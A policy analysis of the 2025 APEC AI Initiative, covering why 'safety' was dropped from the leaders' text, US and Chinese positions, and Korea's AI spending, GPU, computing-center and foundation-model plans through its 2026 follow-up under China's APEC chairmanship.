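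The Initiative's clauses on public services, small firms, energy use, training and digital literacy cover largely the same topics as the innovation and inclusivity sections of the Seoul ministers' statement. The Initiative has no counterpart to the statement's section on severe risks and thresholds. It places no duties on the developers of frontier models, and it mentions companies mainly as investors, partners and users of AI.

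The Initiative reuses whole phrases from the Incheon statement. The ministers had listed "safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability", and the leaders kept the last four in the same order but dropped "safety". The rest of that clause comes from another Incheon sentence, about a "proactive, balanced, and human-centered approach", without the word "proactive". The Initiative also copies a sentence on infrastructure almost word for word, but adds "secure". Given such close editing, the omission of "safety" was probably deliberate.

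Korea's own early wording changed too. In March it proposed principles for using AI in an "inclusive and sustainable manner", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *First Senior Officials’ Meeting of APEC 2025 Successfully Held in Gyeongju* (2025). APEC's outline in May kept both adjectives, but by November APEC was describing the growth and the infrastructure as "resilient".

### The night before the declaration

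Public accounts of the final negotiations are about trade. On 30 October, Foreign Minister Cho Hyun said that agreement on the leaders' declaration was very close, but that negotiators were still arguing over the words "free trade" in the ministers' statement (Asia Business Daily, *Foreign Minister Cho Hyun*, 2025). The talks lasted until 7:30 a.m. on 1 November, Asia Business Daily reported. Lee told the closing press conference that the main dispute had been whether to include a chapter on trade and investment in the declaration (Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*, 2025).

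The leaders' declaration kept the chapter but left out the World Trade Organization because of strong American opposition, according to Adnkronos' *APEC Leaders Adopt Declaration without WTO Reference* (2025). The leaders also dropped their usual reference to a free, open and non-discriminatory trade environment, as MLex (2025) noted. The ministers kept the WTO in their own statement, so each side had a text it could cite. In the Japanese ministry's copy of the declaration, a paragraph on digital policy ends with half a sentence, possibly because of haste.

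In a statement reproduced by Smart City Korea (2025), Lee's office said that Korea had mediated between the United States, China, Japan and Russia. Diplomatic sources in Financial News' *‘Gyeongju Declaration’ Omits Multilateral Free Trade Language* (2025) also said that reconciling Washington and Beijing had been difficult. That report partly credits the meeting between Trump and Xi on 30 October, which eased relations before the leaders had to agree on a text. Trump then flew home, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented him.

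### Washington, Beijing and the word "safety"

The American position on AI had hardened since Incheon, at least in tone. In September Kratsios told a United Nations debate that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios (2025). He said much the same in New Delhi the following February, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The APEC AI Initiative conflicted little with this position. Its reviews are voluntary, its leaders acknowledge members' "different approaches to their respective AI policies", and its infrastructure clauses favour investment that American companies would want to supply.

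Chinese President Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization through which countries would cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards (Xi, 2025, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*). He also offered to help APEC members improve AI literacy and narrow the digital divide. According to Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025), these were his first comments on the proposed organization, which Beijing had launched as an initiative earlier that year, and Chinese officials have suggested Shanghai as its headquarters.

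Neither the Initiative nor the Gyeongju Declaration mentions the proposed organization. China still accepted both texts, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 32nd APEC Economic Leaders’ Meeting* (2025) lists the Initiative among the summit's results. China could endorse a modest document without giving up a more ambitious plan, especially as it would host APEC in 2026.

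None of these governments has explained the removal of "safety", but the United States is the most likely to have sought it. In February 2025 it refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which China and Korea both signed, and in June it dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI safety institute. China had less reason to object to the word, since Xi told the leaders in Gyeongju that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair".

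But the Americans had accepted "safety" in Incheon less than three months earlier. Perhaps the White House reviewed the leaders' text more strictly than the ministers'. Or Korea may have removed the word before anyone complained, to keep AI out of a negotiation already in trouble over trade. Safety had never been central to Korea's APEC proposal, so Korea would have given up little by dropping the word.

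Korea could also have stated its own view on AI safety in a separate chair's statement, which a chair can issue on any subject that divides members. It had issued one in Incheon because some delegations wanted to raise Ukraine and Gaza and others thought APEC was the wrong place for security issues (APEC, 2025). A statement on AI safety would have publicized a disagreement with Washington in the same week that Lee was settling a trade deal with Trump.

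### Lee's AI basic society

Lee focused his own remarks on access to AI. At the session on 1 November, he promised that Korea would bring about a "Global AI Basic Society" in which all of humanity benefits equally from AI, according to *President Lee* (Seong, 2025). Within Korea, the policy means universal access to AI. Lee told the leaders that it was the most important principle of Korea's AI policy. He also listed data centers, training and better regulation as ways to let global companies innovate freely in Korea.

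Lee's office said the APEC AI Initiative reflected this vision. The initiative doesn't use the phrase "AI basic society", but its goal on capacity includes laying "the foundation for a society where everyone benefits from technological advancements", words the leaders repeated in the Gyeongju Declaration. This wording is probably Lee's idea in a form the other economies could accept. It doesn't commit them to any particular level of access, and a government could claim to be pursuing the goal by offering a few training courses.

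Lee also told the leaders that the world's top four AI economies were all APEC members. He didn't name them, but Son points to 2024 figures from the World Intellectual Property Organization, in which China, Japan, South Korea and the United States had the most generative AI patent families. Ranking economies by patents favors Korea, which had many patents but no models of the largest size.

### Is the agreement worth much?

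An obvious criticism of the Initiative is that it doesn't require members to do anything. GDN Online noted that the leaders had not mentioned AI regulation, and MLex described the whole summit as ending in "a consensus to keep pursuing consensus", though it counted holding the 21 members together as an achievement. The text supports the criticism, since a government that already trains its officials and seeks investment in data centers can carry on as before and report that it is implementing the Initiative.

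Lee's office called the Initiative the first leaders' agreement on AI to include both the United States and China. The Atlantic Council made the broader claim that it was the first documented AI agreement both had endorsed. The broader claim is wrong, because both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which warned of serious and even catastrophic harm from frontier AI, and both accepted the Incheon statement. Even the narrower claim needs a qualification, because G20 leaders, including Trump and Xi, welcomed a set of AI principles in Osaka in 2019, one of which was about safety. The Initiative is new in that leaders of both countries adopted a separate text devoted to AI, but it contains less on safety than the two countries had accepted before.

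Still, the American signature mattered. Only weeks after rejecting global governance of AI at the UN, the United States joined China in signing a text that puts AI on the agenda of a yearly APEC meeting until 2030. Officials who meet regularly may reach agreements that their leaders would not have committed to in advance.

Some also think APEC's loose methods suit AI. In May 2025 the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) in Cambridge published an argument that APEC's practical cooperation across very different political systems may produce more resilient AI frameworks than the Western debate about universal rules. In APEC's report on a July 2026 forum, Eduardo Pedrosa, the head of its secretariat, called the Initiative "a practical framework" for sharing expertise.

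That is plausible for most of the twelve actions. If Peru learns from Singapore how to train civil servants, both can gain, and nobody needs to enforce anything. Severe risks from frontier models are different because a developer that takes fewer precautions can get ahead of its rivals, and each government has to worry that others will let their companies do so. Removing that worry would take commitments that outsiders can check, not just voluntary exchanges of good practice, and APEC has no such commitments on AI.

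Members could still use the forum to work on safety. The leaders invited APEC's committees and working groups to build the Initiative into their own plans, and the Incheon statement, which supports more work on safety, remains an agreed text. China was the first host that could take up this work.

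## Korea's AI strategy and the follow-up to Gyeongju in 2026

Three days after the Gyeongju summit, President Lee asked the National Assembly for 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. A year later he asked for much more, and Korea plans to spend 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) on AI, chips and data centers in 2027, plus 4.7 trillion won on an AI model of its own (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*).

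Lee's two totals probably cover different things. Stan describes the 2027 figure as nearly double the previous year's, but it is more than double Lee's earlier total of 10.1 trillion, so it may include chip or data center spending that the earlier total left out. Even so, spending is growing very fast, while the country's AI safety institute has six technical evaluators.

### Chips, a computing center and a Korean model

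Three of the government's promises have deadlines, and two of them concern graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run most large AI models.

| Promise | Deadline | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The state acquires at least 50,000 advanced GPUs | End of 2028 | A 2025 supplementary budget paid for about 13,000; Lee's 2026 budget request included 15,000 more |
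| A National AI Computing Center opens with 15,000 advanced chips | 2028 | Construction began in August 2026 |
| Korean models reach 95% of the performance of the world's best | 2027 | Two of the five original teams left the contest in January 2026 |

The GPU deadline comes from the national AI action plan for 2026–2028, which the presidential AI council and the science ministry published in February 2026. The council moved the government's target date for having 50,000 GPUs from 2030 to 2028 and warned that 50,000 would still be too few for a top-three AI power. It also gave the ministry until mid-2026 to survey the GPUs already in the country, so the government apparently set its target without a reliable count of what Korea had.

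In 2025 the government twice invited companies to build the computing center with public money and got no bids, largely because it wanted a majority stake and the right to make its partners buy that stake back. It dropped both conditions, and that October a consortium led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, submitted the only bid. The partners broke ground on 3 August 2026 in Haenam, on the south-west coast, and plan to have the 15,000 chips in place by 2028, as 김 reported. Until then, researchers and start-ups depend on GPUs that the state has placed with commercial cloud companies.

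In August 2025 the government began a contest to develop a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. It chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, and gave them computing power and data. It planned to eliminate teams about every six months until two remained, and it required them to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 it eliminated NC AI because of its scores, and Naver Cloud, one of the country's strongest developers, because its model used an image-processing component with trained weights from Qwen, a Chinese model family. A start-up, Motif Technologies, joined the three remaining teams in February.

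The project has also released 29 of its training data sets to people outside the contest, ZDNet Korea reported in late August. They contain 1.56 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. The 4.7 trillion won for a Korean model first appeared in a science ministry plan in September, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). That one project would cost more than the government's entire AI budget for 2025.

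### What companies promised in Gyeongju

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came to Gyeongju during the week of the summit and announced that his company would supply Korea with more than 260,000 GPUs over several years. The country had about 65,000 at the time. Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and the government would each get up to 50,000, and Naver would get 60,000.

The government's share is the same 50,000 chips it was already planning to acquire, so adding the two figures would count those chips twice. The announcement was also a sales agreement, so the Korean buyers have to pay for the chips. About four-fifths are for four large companies, which want them for chip factories, cars, robots and cloud services. Universities and small firms will mostly have to apply for time on the government's share.

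Amazon Web Services promised at least $5 billion for data centers in Korea by 2031. It was one of seven foreign companies that together pledged $9 billion over five years. The companies announced their pledges before the leaders adopted the APEC AI Initiative, so none of them resulted from the agreement. But Lee, as host, had the heads of these companies in one small city for a week and used the opportunity well.

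Korea's longer-term plans require far more private money than this. On 29 June 2026, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon presented a plan to promote more than 1,000 trillion won ($650 billion) of investment in AI data centers by 2035, according to the Thai news site RYT9. At the 2027 rate of spending, the state alone would need 47 years to cover that amount, so the figure is best read as a hope that companies will invest.

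### Is Korea third?

The government has not tied its top-three target to any published ranking. In the action plan, the council divides the ambition into smaller ones:

- Korea should be first in the world in "physical AI", meaning AI that runs robots and other machines, by 2030.
- It should be first in manufacturing by 2030, with the help of AI.
- It should be among the top three in humanoid robots by 2028.
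- Its share of the world market for system semiconductors, the chips that process data rather than store it, should rise from about 3% to at least 10% by 2030.

Only the last of these has a number that an outsider could easily check. For the others, the government could choose a favourable measure afterwards.

Outside rankings differ on where Korea stands in AI. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which combines indicators such as research, investment, talent and infrastructure, moved Korea from seventh to fourth in its 2025 edition, behind the United States, China and India. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, called Korea the clear number three after several of the contest's teams released strong models.

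So Korea has a fair claim to third place on the quality of its best models, and a weaker one on broader measures. One good release from another country could overturn the claim based on models. Third place can also be far behind first. Korea scored about 17 points in the Stanford ranking, and the United States scored almost 79. The countries from fourth to tenth were within two points, so a small change in the weights could move Korea several places without any change in what its companies can do.

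### APEC at the head of Korea's AI diplomacy

The action plan has 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, each with a responsible ministry and a deadline. Of the recommendations, 266 are due before the end of 2026, less than eleven months after publication. The council groups the tasks under three aims: building up the AI industry, spreading AI through the economy and the state, and contributing to a global "AI basic society".

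The APEC AI Initiative comes under the third aim. In its summary of Korea's AI diplomacy, the council puts the Initiative first, ahead of the United Nations and the global AI summits, as the vehicle for spreading a Korean agenda on technology and rules. It wants Korea to become an AI hub centred on APEC. Several of the plan's deadlines follow from that:

| Task | Lead ministry | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
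| Plans for the Asia-Pacific AI Center and a special AI zone | Science | June 2026 |
| AI officers at selected embassies | Foreign affairs | June 2026 |
| A plan for a global AI investment fund | Science | December 2026 |
| A plan to carry out the APEC AI Initiative, with regular checks until 2030 | Foreign affairs | December 2026 |
| A strategy for Korean AI firms in APEC and other foreign markets | Industry | December 2026 |

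The last task is openly commercial. The council tells the industry ministry to connect its export strategy to the work on the Initiative, to gain influence in emerging economies with weaker digital infrastructure, and to take an early lead in the world AI market. The foreign ministry is to treat partners differently according to their wealth. Korea would do joint research and enter other markets with the United States and the European Union. With south-east Asian and other developing countries, it would exchange staff, hold seminars and run projects on problems such as disasters, health and ageing.

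These aims can coexist. A Vietnamese official who learns to use AI in Korea benefits from the training and may later buy a Korean system. But a government that sells AI to its neighbours has some reason to teach them about AI's advantages before its dangers. In October 2026 Korea's finance minister repeated the more generous aim, promising to help build a global AI basic society that leaves no country behind, according to The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026).

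The council plans to do most of its AI safety work through forums other than APEC. In a separate task, it wants the AI safety institute to do joint research with its American, British and Japanese counterparts and to lead the development of a safety framework compatible with foreign rules by the end of 2026. The foreign ministry is to shape international norms with like-minded countries through bodies such as the OECD and the G7. The council leaves APEC out of this task, and its only safety proposal under the APEC task is that members work on ways to verify that the AI they adopt is safe and trustworthy.

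That division is sensible if the aim is to get results. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, and the United States had just helped produce an APEC text without the word "safety". But it means Korea will discuss severe risks mostly with governments that already share its concerns. When explaining the safety task, the council mentions that Korea attended the British safety summit but does not name the Seoul summit, which Korea co-hosted.

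### The Asia-Pacific AI Center

On 19 November 2026, just over a year after the Gyeongju summit, Lee told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the Asia-Pacific AI Center was "now being established" and would be a hub for regional cooperation, according to *Lee outlines Korea's role in APEC cooperation on AI, energy, inclusive growth* (2026). That account gives no site, operator, budget or opening date. The Electronic Times, a Korean technology newspaper, used a vaguer phrase in its headline, closer to "in the works".

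The science ministry was supposed to have a plan for the center by the end of June. Two weeks later, the mayor of Gyeongju was still campaigning to host it. The mayor's opinion article, 주 (2026), in *[기고] APEC의 성공, 이제는 아태 AI센터로 이어져야 한다*, argued that the center's real purpose is international cooperation, so the government should not choose a location for its research strength alone. Gyeongju has conference halls, hotels and experience of hosting 21 delegations. Pohang, a nearby industrial city with strong research institutes, could handle research and trials, while Gyeongju handled training, policy exchange and visitors.

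The mayor has an interest in promoting his own city, but his argument has some merit. The center that the leaders acknowledged is for training and sharing information, and officials on a two-week course need classrooms and lodging more than a supercomputer. The drawback is that the city is far from the people who would teach them, since most of Korea's AI companies and ministries are in or around Seoul and Sejong.

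주 also writes that Korea is basing the project on official development assistance (foreign aid). If the center's money comes mainly from the aid budget, that would limit whom it can serve, because fewer than half of APEC's members qualify for such aid. Korea could use it to train officials from Peru or the Philippines, but would need other money for joint work with Australia, Japan or Singapore, which have much of the region's expertise in testing AI models.

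### Two projects with similar names

Korea is also planning a special AI zone for the Asia-Pacific and a Global AI Hub, and Korean cities have been competing for all three projects at once.

| Project | Purpose | Who is preparing it | Known money | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific AI Center | Training, innovation and information-sharing for APEC members | Science ministry | No published total; Korea pays | Gyeongju has bid |
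| Asia-Pacific special AI zone (AHAP) | Trials of AI products by Korean and foreign companies | Science ministry and NIPA, its IT industry agency | 10.5 billion won in 2026 | Seven eligible regions |
| Global AI Hub | A base in Korea for the AI work of UN bodies | Science ministry and NIA, its information society agency | 500 million won to choose a site | Several cities and provinces interested |

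The special zone also grew out of the Gyeongju summit, and the early plans for it were ambitious. In July 2026, the Electronic Times reported that the government wanted a zone free of regulation for developing and testing AI in fields such as medicine and robotics. Companies there would get priority access to state GPUs and data, and officials were considering visa-free entry for foreign AI specialists. Ulsan and Pohang had already offered to host it.

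The programme that opened in September was much smaller. According to *정부, 아태 AI 특화지구 7곳 확정…지역 거점 '글로벌 실증허브'로* (이, 2026), the ministry invited applications from seven regions that already had state-supported digital centers, and none of these regions includes Ulsan or Pohang. Regions can expect an average of 2.3 billion won each over two years. If all seven got that amount, the total would be about 16 billion won ($12 million), less than a thousandth of the 2027 AI budget.

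In the first year, a region finds a local problem and companies that can try to solve it. A city might test self-driving buses that run on demand, or several factories in an industrial park might link their production and quality data. In the second year, the money helps the companies find investors and customers abroad. It can also pay for advice on foreign rules, including assessments under the EU's AI Act and AI Verify, Singapore's scheme for testing AI systems. The ministry prefers groups led by a Korean AI company with a foreign partner. This may be useful industrial policy, but it has little to do with the cooperation between governments that the leaders agreed to in Gyeongju.

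The Global AI Hub is a project for the United Nations, and APEC has no part in it. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok presented it in Seoul on 21 May 2026 alongside the heads of the International Labour Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and other UN bodies. In April, the National Assembly had approved 500 million won for choosing a site, the Electronic Times reported. A UN hub would probably bring Korea more prestige than an APEC training center. It may also compete with the center for staff and attention, because the same ministry is responsible for both.

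### China's year as host

China took the APEC chair in 2026 and kept AI on the agenda. A forum in Chengdu in July produced a statement on AI, and ministers also discussed it during the year.

When APEC's ministers for small businesses met in Guangzhou on 4 September, China also announced a center of its own, an Asia-Pacific cooperation center based in that city to help small and medium-sized firms with AI, according to the state broadcaster China Radio International. The Gyeongju text, which gave Korea's center no special standing, allows for this.

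An announcement in state media is weak evidence that an institution is operating. But ten months after Gyeongju, China had named a city and defined a group of users, while Korea had not yet announced a site for a center it had promised first. Small firms in the region might gain from having both institutions, but a government with few officials to spare may have to choose which courses to send them to. The courses will probably feature the host's models and technical standards.

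In Shenzhen, Lee offered to share with APEC members Korea's experience of building advanced models with private companies, expanding its computing infrastructure and using AI in factories. According to *President pitches AI, energy security, inclusive growth to APEC* (Lee Dasom, 2026), he again promoted a society in which everyone benefits from AI, this time presenting it as the standard for a new era. He also pointed to a digital innovation fund, launched at Korea's initiative, that has supported about 100 projects in member economies. The fund is modest, but Korea could use it for AI training before the center opens.

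The leaders' text from Shenzhen includes a line on the malicious misuse of AI. The APEC AI Initiative, from a year earlier, has nothing like it, so the leaders went further on this point under China's chairmanship. Governments can agree on misuse more easily than on most other dangers, because they all object to criminals and terrorists using AI, and none has to accept that its own companies' models may be unsafe. The line overlaps with the Seoul ministers' concern about chemical and biological weapons, but not with their concern about models that evade human oversight.
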